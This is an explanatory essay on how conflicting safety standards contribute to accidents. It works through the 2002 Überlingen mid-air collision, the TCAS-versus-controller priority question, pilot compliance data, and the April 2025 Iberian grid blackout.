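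The conclusion is too strong even if all four premises are true. False predictions do not always cause accidents, because people can notice them, ask questions and correct course, and people who know about a difference can allow for it. Sometimes there is also no other instruction for the mistake to conflict with. In the European radar data, both aircraft received an instruction in only 172 of 1,084 encounters. In the rest, a crew that went the wrong way still risked getting too close to the other aircraft, but could not disrupt a matching TCAS instruction because the other crew had none. The argument can establish only that differences at a meeting point make an accident more likely. How much more likely depends on the time and distance available, and on whether anyone knew about the difference.

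### Would a single rule have prevented it?

To judge whether a difference contributed to a particular accident, the first step is to imagine the same events with everyone under one of the rules, then under the other. For the two trains:

| Train in front | Train behind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at dark signals | Stops at dark signals | Both wait |
| Passes at 30 km/h | Passes at 30 km/h | They move along in file |
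| Stops at dark signals | Passes at 30 km/h | Collision |
| Passes at 30 km/h | Stops at dark signals | The gap between them grows |

Either rule would have prevented the collision if both trains had followed it, so the difference contributed. Now suppose the front train had stopped because its motor failed. The trains would still collide if everyone passed dark signals at 30 km/h, but not if everyone stopped at them. The fault then lies in the second country's rule, which is dangerous whenever a train ahead might stop, even if both countries adopt it. People who call for common standards after an accident often miss this distinction. If the collision would have happened under either rule, for instance because the rear train's brakes had failed, the difference is irrelevant.

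The table also shows that the same two rules are harmless when the trains run in the opposite order. A railway could operate for years with this inconsistency before an unsafe combination occurred.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes using why-because analysis, a formal version of this test, for accidents involving robots. Investigators draw a graph of events and check each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. They can also prove formally that the graph is correct, though a proof cannot make up for facts that nobody recorded.

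The test is less useful for some kinds of inconsistency than others. If the standards left a gap, the analyst has no existing rule to extend and must invent one, and it is easy to invent a rule that would have prevented the accident. If two groups interpreted the same rule differently, the analyst has to ask whether either interpretation would have prevented the accident if both groups had used it.

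*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) raises a broader objection, drawing on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Explanations that trace a failure through a chain of events tend to single out technical faults and operators' errors, and to overlook the wider system that produced them. The paper also cites research on automated decisions in which "what if" findings did not always correspond to something people could do. Similarly, "if both countries had shared a rule" leaves out which rule they would have agreed on, who would have rewritten the train's software, and whether drivers would have followed the rule.

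### What investigators wrote, and what else explains it

It also matters whether the investigators named the difference, and where. The evidence is much stronger if they listed it as a cause or contributing factor than if they mentioned it only as background. A recommendation to harmonise rules falls in between, since investigators can recommend an improvement without finding that its absence caused the accident.

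An accident report's failure to mention a difference in standards is only weak evidence that the difference did not matter. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) observes that accident analysts often close their reports with too little detail to draw helpful conclusions. Some countries also investigate less thoroughly than others. ICAO (2025) found that states' implementation of their safety-oversight systems averaged 67.71% globally at the end of 2024, with accident investigation the weakest area at 56.05%.

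Those who help with an investigation may also have an interest in its result. The US safety board relies on manufacturers, operators and the aviation regulator to help with its investigations. *Sources of Failure*, a textbook chapter on incident reporting, quotes a RAND report warning that the parties most likely to help are also likely to be defendants in lawsuits over the same accident. The regulator may have written one of the standards in question, which would give it a reason to prefer explanations that don't blame that standard.

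Finally, staffing, equipment or design may also explain the accident. Suppose the railway's control centre had one person on duty that night instead of two, nobody was free to radio the second driver, and the second train had no automatic brake that could detect an obstacle. More staff might have prevented the collision, and either a suitable brake or a common rule would have, so the lack of each can be a contributing factor.

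They can differ, though, in how much good fixing them would do. The automatic brake would also protect against a broken-down train, a fallen tree or a driver who ignores the rules, while a common rule would protect only against this misunderstanding. So a difference in standards can contribute to an accident and fixing it can still be a poor use of the next million pounds. The case for fixing the difference is stronger when no single piece of equipment would have helped, or when the same difference keeps appearing in near misses.

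### Hindsight, and the flights nobody investigates

Woods and colleagues' warning about judging decisions by their outcomes applies to standards too. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias. In studies of hindsight bias, people estimate how likely several outcomes are, learn which one happened, and then rate that outcome as more likely than they did before. In studies of outcome bias, people rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly. An investigator with hindsight bias will exaggerate how predictable it was that two rules would clash. Outcome bias will make the official who approved the difference between the rules look careless, even if the approval was reasonable at the time.

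*Sources of Failure* describes a similar mistake about companies. Investigators sometimes conclude from a serious accident that a company had a bad attitude to safety, when it may have ignored some hazards and worked hard on others.

Standards differ in so many ways that an investigator who compares two countries' rules after an accident will nearly always find differences, and one of them will probably look relevant. It helps to ask whether anyone had identified that difference as dangerous before the accident. Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind many famous disasters were well known in advance and that organisations failed to act on them. However, they chose their cases because disasters followed, and people rarely count the warnings that no disaster followed.

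The same selection problem affects every collection of accident reports. Suppose investigators found a difference in standards in 60 out of 100 accidents. That sounds damning, but what it means depends on how common such differences are on ordinary flights:

| Ordinary flights with such a difference | Accident rate with a difference, compared with the rate without |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6 times as high |
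| 60% | The same |
| 80% | Less than half as high |

Accident reports provide the 60 but not the figures in the left-hand column. Even with those figures, an analyst would have to allow for the possibility that flights involving two countries' rules are longer or busier than others.

Routine data are a partial remedy. Michalski and Drozdowski used data from more than nine million flight hours and a million encounters between aircraft, nearly all of which would never be investigated. They found no significant difference in compliance between crews of aircraft registered in countries under the European Union's aviation safety regulator and other crews. This is mild evidence against the idea that foreign crews are less predictable. But the duty to follow TCAS is much the same everywhere, so the comparison is weak evidence about crews whose rules conflict, and some of the samples were too small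 to be reliable. A better test would sort ordinary encounters by whether the two crews had trained under conflicting rules, but radar does not record crews' training.

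## When people and machines give opposite orders

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by giving instructions that crews must normally obey. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on most airliners, issues its own instructions when that separation has broken down. It does not factor in the controller's orders, and controllers often learn of a TCAS instruction only when the pilot reports it. A pilot can therefore receive orders to descend and to climb within seconds of each other. The United States required TCAS on larger airliners from the end of 1993, but for about ten years afterwards the international rules did not clearly settle which order the pilot should follow.

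### How two aircraft agree on opposite manoeuvres

TCAS needs no equipment on the ground. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, and every second it recalculates how long remains until that aircraft is closest. The German air accident bureau (BFU) gives the warning thresholds in its report on the Überlingen collision, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). Above about 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a first warning, "traffic, traffic", when 48 seconds remain. The crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, typically an order to climb or descend.

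The two aircraft must not move in the same direction. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how modern transponders, called Mode S, let aircraft exchange the direction of an avoidance manoeuvre over a data link. One crew then gets "climb" and the other "descend" at almost the same moment. If the other aircraft has only an older transponder, TCAS can still issue an advisory but cannot coordinate it, according to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020).

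TCAS performs the first three of the four stages of a task and leaves the last, carrying out the action, to the pilot. Its algorithms assume that the pilot takes five seconds to react, then accelerates the aircraft at 0.25 g until it reaches the required rate. If the advisory later changes, they assume a delay of 2.5 seconds, according to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*.

The usual required rate of climb or descent is 1,500 feet per minute. If both crews respond in the standard way 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, one will have climbed about 700 feet by then and the other will have descended about 700 feet. If one crew goes the wrong way at the same rate, both aircraft climb or descend together and the vertical gap between them barely grows.

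### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at right angles over southern Germany, near Überlingen, in airspace that controllers in Zurich managed on Germany's behalf.

The Boeing reached 36,000 feet at 21:29:50 (two hours behind local time), and the Tupolev's crew called Zurich from the same height 21 seconds later. The aircraft were still 64 nautical miles apart, and the controller did not notice the conflict. The BFU calculated that he needed to order the Tupolev down by 21:33:49 to keep the required separation, but he gave the order a minute after that.

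| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS issues "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. The Boeing's copilot has just left his seat to go to the lavatory. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. The message takes almost eight seconds. |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down. In the same second, TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing. They are 7.1 nautical miles apart. |
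| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts to descend. |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS is calling for a climb. The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend, and the instructor acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent. The controller does not hear it. |
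| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev. The copilot again points out that it is calling for a climb. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. All 71 people die. |

No one involved had all the relevant information. The Tupolev's crew did not know that TCAS had directed the Boeing to descend, and the controller did not know that TCAS had issued any advisory. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24, by which time he had turned to another aircraft at a second workstation. He had also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was at ten o'clock, so the instructor probably searched the wrong part of the sky. The copilot who questioned the descent had no assigned role on the flight and was sitting behind the two pilots at the controls.

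The crews could see each other's lights, but the aircraft were closing at about 365 metres per second, and in the dark neither crew could judge the other's height until the last few seconds.

TCAS could have reversed its advisories and sent the Boeing up, but the version on board would do so only if the aircraft had swapped places vertically and were more than 100 feet apart in the new order. Both were descending at nearly the same rate and were less than 100 feet apart for much of the time, so the conditions were never met.

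Either order would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same source. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found in simulations that the first advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had flown them accurately. The BFU concluded that the controller's late order would have worked if TCAS had not reacted. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by impact, so it would have passed that far beneath a Boeing that had stayed level. The mismatch therefore contributed to the accident, by the test applied earlier to the two trains.

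### Who came first in each document

The BFU argued that a TCAS advisory must take priority over a controller's instruction. TCAS issues an advisory only when other protection has failed, and a crew that stops to consult the controller may use up the time left to avoid a collision. The bureau then checked whether the documents in force that night made this priority clear.

| Document | What it provided | Who came first in a conflict |
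|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 2, rules of the air | The pilot must take whatever action best averts a collision, including manoeuvres based on advisories | The pilot's judgement |
| ICAO Annex 10, technical standards | Crews must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory | TCAS |
| ICAO Doc 8168, flight procedures | Advisories assist pilots, who keep "their best judgement and full authority" | The pilot's judgement |
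| ICAO Doc 4444, air traffic procedures | A controller must not try to change the flight path after a pilot reports an advisory | TCAS, but only once the pilot has reported |
| ICAO State Letter, 1997 | In training, pilots respond in the proper direction within five seconds | TCAS, by implication |
| Manufacturer's pilot guide | TCAS is a "backup" to air traffic control, but pilots must follow an advisory that conflicts with a clearance, except in an emergency | The controller on one reading, TCAS on another |
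| Tu-154M flight manual | Obeying controllers and keeping a lookout matter most, but manoeuvres against an advisory are prohibited | The controller in one passage, TCAS in another |
| German aeronautical handbook | Pilots should follow advisories unless they see the traffic and judge that no change is needed, and should never go the opposite way | TCAS, in wording the BFU found unclear |
| German air traffic order | Pilots remain responsible for avoiding collisions, including when they act on TCAS "recommendations" | Unclear |
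| FAA circular, 2001 | Pilots should respond immediately unless this is unsafe or they can see the traffic and be sure of staying clear | TCAS |

Doc 8168 set out how crews should use the equipment, so it was the natural place to settle the question, but it did not cover an advisory that came at the same time as a controller's order. Annex 10 was much clearer, but it was a volume of technical specifications, which the BFU considered a poor place for an instruction to pilots.

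Doc 4444 relied on pilots to report an advisory promptly. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, partly because the captain was flying alone and partly because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency. Their exchange kept the Tupolev descending and helped delay the report that might have revealed the danger.

The Tu-154M manual contradicted itself. Once the advisory sounded, one passage prohibited the manoeuvre the controller had ordered. Another described the response to a "climb" advisory as a recommendation, and a third required the crew to get contact with the conflicting traffic before following an advisory. A careful reader might conclude that the specific prohibition overrides the manual's general praise for controllers, but the instructor had about three seconds between the advisory and his reply to the copilot.

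The Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, had already advised pilots in an October 1998 leaflet to follow TCAS if its instructions conflicted with a controller's. The leaflet had no legal force for either aircraft, because neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, was a member.

A Russian right-of-way rule also favoured the descent. Russia had published it as a difference from the international rules, as the Chicago Convention allows. When two aircraft converged at the same height, the pilot who saw the other aircraft on the left had to descend, and the one who saw it on the right had to climb. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, so under this rule the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing climbed, the reverse of the TCAS advisories. German rules applied in that airspace, and the BFU considered that right-of-way rules had no practical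 significance in the accident. The habit of following the Russian rule could still have made descending feel natural to the Tupolev's crew, but that is speculation.

The BFU named the rules as a systemic cause, calling them "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". This does not show that the manual's wording determined what the instructor did. The BFU gave three possible reasons for his decision but could not tell which applied: he trusted controllers, he had reservations about TCAS, or he did not know that the Boeing would probably receive the opposite advisory.

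Timing and training may also have mattered. The controller spoke first, and the BFU assumed that the crew would otherwise have followed TCAS. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in the classroom but had never practised with it in a simulator, because their airline had no suitable one. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, but never with an advisory that contradicted a controller. Clearer wording would have removed one reason to keep descending, but a crew already committed to a descent might still have been slow to reverse it.

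### What happens when some crews obey each source

The danger of crews responding differently to conflicting orders can be seen in a simple model, invented here for illustration. A share *p* of crews obey TCAS, and the rest obey only the controller. The controller orders aircraft A to descend just as TCAS tells its crew to climb. TCAS tells aircraft B's crew to descend, but the controller says nothing to them. If they obey only the controller, B stays level.

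| A's crew obeys | B's crew obeys | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | TCAS | *p*² | A climbs and B descends |
| TCAS | Controller | *p*(1−*p*) | A climbs and B stays level |
| Controller | Controller | (1−*p*)² | A descends and B stays level |
| Controller | TCAS | *p*(1−*p*) | Both descend |

If a share *p* of crews obey TCAS and the rest obey the controller, the aircraft go the same way with probability *p*(1−*p*). This probability is zero when all crews obey the same source, 0.09 when a tenth obey TCAS, and highest, at 0.25, when crews split evenly. Persuading more crews to obey TCAS can therefore increase the risk at first. Raising the share from a tenth to a half would nearly triple the risk in this situation.

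The model assumes that the two crews choose independently with the same *p*, act at once, and do not change their minds. It leaves out reversed advisories and crews that respond weakly or ignore both sources. The result is not a collision rate, because two aircraft descending together will not necessarily collide.

Dropping the assumption of a single *p* makes the model more like Überlingen. If crews from one airline always obey controllers and crews from another always obey TCAS, the probability is 1 when the controller gives the conflicting instruction to the first airline's aircraft. It is 0 when the second airline's aircraft receives the instruction, just as the two trains were safe in the opposite order.

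The risk is zero under either uniform rule, but the two are not equally good. The model assumes the controller has noticed the conflict and given a workable order. If the controller says nothing, crews that obey only controllers stay level and may collide, while crews that obey TCAS move apart. TCAS also uses more current information, because it recalculates every second, while the Zurich radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. Controllers have some advantages, such as a view of traffic over a wider area and of aircraft whose transponders don't report altitude, but these matter more when there are minutes to spare than when there are 35 seconds.

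### One controller, no visual alert and no telephone

The crews would not have received opposite orders if the control centre had separated the aircraft in time. Three problems at the centre are rival explanations for the accident.

The first was staffing. Two controllers were on duty, but one left to rest at about 21:15, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The other had to handle all of Zurich's airspace with help from an assistant who was not qualified to control traffic. He was working at two screens with different scales and radio frequencies when a delayed Airbus needed guidance to Friedrichshafen. The BFU thought he could normally have handled the three aircraft safely, but nobody was there to catch his mistake.

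Technicians were also working on the computer system that night, and their work disabled the visual alert for aircraft getting too close. The controller did not know it was off. The alert would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, almost two minutes before he gave his order. A separate audible alert sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room noticed it.

The same work shut down the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup system had a fault. The Zurich controller lost time trying to reach Friedrichshafen, and Karlsruhe couldn't warn him about the conflict, which appeared on a controller's screen there at 21:33:24. Karlsruhe staff started calling Zurich 12 seconds later and tried 11 times without success. If the first call had been answered immediately, the Zurich controller would have had more than a minute longer to act.

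The evidence for these explanations is strong, but the BFU did not list them all as separate causes. The systemic causes it listed included the failure to keep workstations staffed and managers' tolerance of one controller working alone at night. Johnson pointed out in his *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for Eurocontrol, that the BFU made recommendations about maintenance and telephones without listing either as a separate cause. He thought the BFU said too little about assessing the risks of such maintenance beforehand. He also found that Swiss air traffic managers had missed chances to learn from two earlier near misses that had similarities to the accident.

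A second controller or a working visual alert would probably have stopped the conflict before TCAS became involved, so the failures in Zurich were at least as important as the inconsistent rules. The crews needed TCAS because of those failures, and it did not save them because one crew followed it while the other followed the controller. However, better staffing in Zurich protects aircraft in Zurich's airspace, while a clear rule on TCAS advisories can protect crews anywhere, whatever has gone wrong on the ground.

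Better software might also have prevented the collision, even without any agreement about priority. Engineers had developed a change to the reversal logic before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, this change would have reversed the advisories and separated the aircraft, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed its new advisory. TCAS 7.1, a later version, has more complex logic that includes such reversals, which *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* attributes partly to Überlingen. That protection still depends on at least one crew obeying TCAS.

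### The warning from Japan and the new rule

A very similar conflict had nearly killed far more people 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Japan confused two flight numbers and gave a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 an order to descend that was meant for a DC-10. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The 747's captain then dived to avoid the DC-10, injuring about 100 people, and the aircraft passed roughly 135 metres apart.

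Both aircraft belonged to the same airline, so differences between countries' rules could not explain why their crews made opposite choices. A shared rule is of little use if it leaves the choice to each pilot's judgement. The ambiguity had already put two airliners on a collision course in this near-collision, so the case for calling it dangerous does not rest only on hindsight.

Japan's accident investigation commission published its report in July 2002, less than two weeks after Überlingen, and asked ICAO to make clear that TCAS takes priority. The BFU made a similar recommendation that October. In November 2003 ICAO amended Doc 8168 to require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. In May 2004 the BFU also asked ICAO to make the wording uniform across its annexes, procedures and guidance, and to audit whether users responded consistently.

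The priority is now explicit. The Swiss aviation regulator, FOCA, says in *Resolution advisories* (2025) that pilots must act on these instructions immediately, even if they contradict air traffic control. Guidance from IATA, the airline association, contains the same rule but adds that crews must follow company procedures, "which may differ from the above". If an airline's procedures differed on this point, its pilots could again face conflicting rules about which order to follow.

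### How often crews obey TCAS now

A clear rule has not produced reliable obedience. The low compliance that Michalski and Drozdowski found in European radar data, described earlier, came from a strict method of assessment. A second method made more allowance for aircraft that had to change their vertical speed a great deal, for example from a climb to a descent. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary last updated in March 2025, gives both sets of results, which remain the newest available for Europe:

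| | Strict method | More lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, at 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Followed, at 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Opposite direction, at 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Opposite direction, at 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

Both methods show that crews fail to fly many advisories as required, but their results differ enormously for the most dangerous response, flying opposite to the advisory. An aircraft that is climbing when its crew receives "descend" will keep climbing for a few seconds even if the pilot reacts correctly. The strict method can count this as an opposite response, while the lenient one gives credit for starting to reverse the climb. The fall from 34% to 17% over four seconds suggests that many of the responses counted as opposite were late ones. The summary does not say which method is better, but suggests that data recorded on board could help to decide.

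Crews had particular difficulty following orders to climb or descend. FlightGlobal reported that, under the strict method, they never followed more than 30% of these orders correctly, however long the advisory lasted. Eurocontrol cautioned that the study was not well suited to showing directly whether these responses made flying less safe. A weak response can still leave plenty of room between the aircraft, especially if the other one moves away.

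These figures cannot supply the model's *p* because they do not identify which advisories contradicted a controller, and a pilot who climbs too slowly is not necessarily obeying anyone else. They also cover only one year, so they cannot show whether ICAO's amendment helped. The study did not investigate why crews failed to comply. Unnecessary alerts could be one reason, since they may make pilots trust TCAS less. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that engineers have struggled to reduce these alerts without making the system less safe.

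Some crews could not receive instructions from TCAS. The same radar recordings showed an average of 122 flights a day in core European airspace with TCAS out of service, and about 50 aircraft a day in a mode that gives traffic warnings but no instructions. Fourteen aircraft flew without TCAS for two weeks, longer than the rules allow. If one of them had met an aircraft with a working system, only the other crew could have received an instruction to climb or descend.

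## When people are given decisions they cannot make in time

A TCAS advisory gives a pilot about half a minute to complete a manoeuvre that takes a few seconds to start. On 28 April 2025, control-room staff at Spain's power grid had less than a minute and a half to stop a rise in voltage, and they had to manually switch much of the equipment that could have stopped it. The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33. More than 50 million people lost electricity, and parts of Spain were without it for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

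ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from regulators and grid operators. The panel published its 472-page final report in March 2026 and found no single cause for the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the official summary, lists many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control and differences in how it is regulated. The panel had one member from Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, and three from the Spanish energy regulator, but experts from two unaffected grid operators led it. It criticised practices that both Spanish bodies had accepted.

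### Voltage, reactive power and shunt reactors

Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire. Spain's main transmission grid has a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), and operators try to keep the voltage within a range around that figure. Excessive voltage can damage equipment, so protective relays disconnect the equipment if the voltage goes too high.

Voltage rises or falls mostly because of reactive power. Current on the grid alternates, so coils, such as those in motors and transformers, store energy in a magnetic field during part of each cycle and return it in the next part. Capacitors do the same with an electric field, but they store energy while coils return it. Reactive power is this back-and-forth flow of energy, which does no useful work. Engineers measure it in megavars (Mvar) to distinguish it from the power customers use, which they measure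 in megawatts (MW). By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it. Too much production raises the voltage, and too much absorption lowers it.

A long transmission line acts like a capacitor when it carries little power, which tends to raise the voltage, and more like a coil when it carries a lot.

A shunt reactor is a large coil that absorbs reactive power, which lowers the voltage. It is either connected or not, so it cannot adjust to a voltage that keeps changing. The large rotating generators in nuclear, gas and hydroelectric plants can adjust by continuously varying their reactive power. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the American electricity research institute EPRI, found that these generators were the only source of fast or automatic voltage control in central and southern Spain.

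Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed proportional to their output. At a power factor of 0.98, a solar plant generating 100 MW absorbs about 20 Mvar. If it cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs about 10 Mvar, even if the voltage is already too high. Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability, according to EPRI (2025).

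Decisions that affected voltage therefore had several holders:

| Equipment | What controlled it | Response to rising voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors | Grid operators, by hand | None until someone connected them |
| Conventional generators | Mostly automatic regulators | Absorb more, within limits |
| Most renewable plants | A fixed ratio | None, and less absorption whenever output fell |
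| Transformers that adjust their own ratio | Automatic on some, manual on others | Typically a wait of 10 to 60 seconds before the first automatic step |
| Overvoltage relays at power plants | Automatic | Disconnect the plant, at once or after a short delay |

The relays were the fastest of these, and they made the problem worse. A relay that disconnects a renewable plant protects the plant's equipment, but the plant then stops absorbing reactive power, so voltage rises elsewhere on the grid.

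### A morning of switching

In the half-hour before Spain's peninsular grid collapsed on 28 April 2025, power oscillated across it for several minutes from 12:03 and again from 12:19. Red Eléctrica's *Incidente en el Sistema Eléctrico Peninsular Español el 28 de abril* (2025) reports that voltage fell as low as 375 kV during these oscillations and that operators disconnected reactors to raise it. This left the grid short of capacity to absorb reactive power.

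They also had to stop the oscillations. Following a procedure agreed with the French operator, they connected more lines, cut exports and set the direct-current cable to France to send a constant amount of power. This worked, but connecting lines and cutting exports both raise voltage. Red Eléctrica then needed plants to generate less, and the cheapest offers in the market came mainly from solar plants in the south. As their output fell, these plants absorbed less reactive power, which raised voltage further.

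By 12:22 the voltage was climbing and the operators had begun reconnecting reactors. They also asked for another gas plant in Andalusia, which needed an hour and a half to start. EPRI's review counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Operators switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours.

About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's press presentation. By then the oscillations had stopped and voltages had settled below 420 kV.

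### Eighty-four seconds

| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut their output | About 500 MW |
| Same minute | Small wind and solar units, including rooftop panels, cut output or disconnect | About 525 MW, estimated |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants disconnect at two substations in Badajoz | 727 MW |
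| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | More plants disconnect |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | More plants disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current cable to France stops, and the grid collapses | All |

The estimate of 525 MW includes some growth in demand, and the panel could not explain why all of the small units stopped. The figure for 12:33:17 is also uncertain. Red Eléctrica could account for only 834 MW, but the fall in frequency implied a loss of more than 1,100 MW.

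The Granada trip shows how each loss led to the next. Before it, the plants behind that transformer were supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 Mvar. After they disconnected, voltage at the grid substation rose from below 418 kV to 424 kV. Voltage also rose at plants elsewhere, and 19 seconds later the Badajoz plants disconnected.

Automatic defences started but did not help. They and the direct-current cable to France were following settings that people had sensibly chosen for other problems. When generation disappears, frequency falls, and the grid sheds load to restore the balance, first pumps at hydroelectric plants and then customers. The panel found that this scheme worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. Shedding load leaves the lines carrying less power, which raises voltage. The cable kept sending 1,000 MW to France almost until the end because operators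 had set it to constant power to calm the oscillations.

### The time operators needed and the time they had

The panel concluded that operators could not connect the remaining reactors in time, because switching by hand requires a decision and then some processing. The time this takes can only be estimated. EPRI's review counted 17 reactors disconnected, five lines connected and two changes to the settings of direct-current equipment during one ten-minute period that morning. Those 24 actions average one every 25 seconds if the operators made them one at a time.

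| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Start a gas plant in Andalusia | 90 minutes |
| Wait for software to reassess the grid's risks | Typically 5 to 15 minutes |
| Switch one reactor or line at the rate above | About 25 seconds |
| **Available** from the start of the rise to the Granada trip | 57 seconds |
| **Available** from the start of the rise to the loss of synchronism | 79 seconds |

At that rate, operators could have connected two reactors before the Granada trip and a third before Spain's grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe's. Several people working in parallel could have connected more. But the estimate allows no time for noticing that this rise was different from the others that morning, and the available readings did not yet show anything wrong. Of the four tests of an allocation, this allocation most clearly fails the one on whether people have enough time to act.

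Red Eléctrica's control room operators also could not see what rooftop panels and other units below 1 MW were doing, so they lacked information about part of the cause of the rise.

European rules for classifying grid incidents are also designed for slower events. gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), which reprints a section of the panel's report, shows that voltage in Spain exceeded 110% of nominal for 16 seconds. An overvoltage counts as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so Spain had no official voltage violation during the first European blackout caused by overvoltage.

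People did have time to make some earlier decisions. One of the plants due to control voltage in Andalusia dropped out on the evening of 27 April. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the panel's interim findings, reports that another unit replaced it overnight, and that Red Eléctrica checked the grid's security in the morning and decided that the plant did not need to be replaced for the rest of the day. People had hours to make this decision, so it was reasonable to give it to them, whether or not they made it well.

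It is less clear whether the operators felt free to overrule the market. EPRI listened to recordings of calls in which the operators discussed a shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south and mentioned the merit order, the market's ranking of plants by price, as an obstacle to getting more. In the recordings, they don't discuss whether they could ignore it. Endesa, a company that owns power plants and helped to pay for the review, supplied the recordings, so they may not be representative. If the operators believed they could not overrule the market, the division of decisions also had a problem with authority, which began well before 12:32.

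### A limit with no room above it

Portugal keeps its 400 kV grid at or below 420 kV, the upper end of the range most of Europe uses, but Spain's upper limit was 435 kV. It was also unclear how often Spain allowed such voltages. They may occur "on occasion" according to the panel's slides, but EPRI, in its review, understood the regulator to allow them continuously.

A higher limit is not dangerous in itself. What matters is how far it lies below the voltage at which power plants disconnect.

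| Voltage on the 400 kV grid | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 420 kV | Upper limit in Portugal |
| 435 kV | Upper limit in Spain, and the highest voltage at which older Spanish generators had to stay connected |
| 440 kV | Voltage that newer Spanish generators had to withstand for at least an hour |

In Spain, the margin between the highest voltage the grid allowed and the voltage at which a plant could disconnect was either zero or 5 kV. With a grid limit of 420 kV, it would have been 15 or 20 kV. Even if grid operators and generators all followed their rules, a plant might still disconnect at a voltage only slightly above what the grid allowed.

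Many plants did not follow their disconnection requirements. The panel found that some had relays set to disconnect below the required voltage, and some had no time delay to let a brief spike pass. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, within both the Spanish and Portuguese limits. The last readings at one of the Badajoz substations were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, within only the Spanish limits.

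The relay at Granada most likely tripped because voltage rose too high on the plants' side of the transformer connecting them to the grid. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer, which can adjust the ratio between its two sides in steps, had settled on a ratio suited to the low voltages of the previous half-hour and did not adjust fast enough when the grid voltage rose. EPRI's review largely agrees, and reports that voltage rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds in some places. The rules on how much voltage a plant must withstand apply where it meets the transmission grid, but the relay was responding to conditions on the plants' side of that point, which left a gap between standards.

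### Would changing the limit or the switching have been enough?

The high limit and the manual switching made each other worse, because a higher limit requires operators to act later, when they have less time to switch equipment by hand. If operators had waited for a breach at Badajoz, they would have had almost no time to respond. Voltage there was still just under 435 kV at the last reading before the plants disconnected, and Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step three seconds after the disconnection. With a limit of 420 kV, the jump at Granada would have counted as a breach 22 seconds before the two countries began to fall out of step. Other substations may have exceeded that limit sooner, but at 25 seconds per action, 22 seconds is not enough to connect even one reactor.

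A lower limit with manual switching would probably have failed if it had served only as an alarm, but it could have worked by changing what operators did earlier. EPRI's review found voltages above the normal range in many places during the morning, and a strict limit would have required operators to deal with them while they still had time to start another plant. But voltages were back below 420 kV at 12:32, so operators might not have kept enough in reserve.

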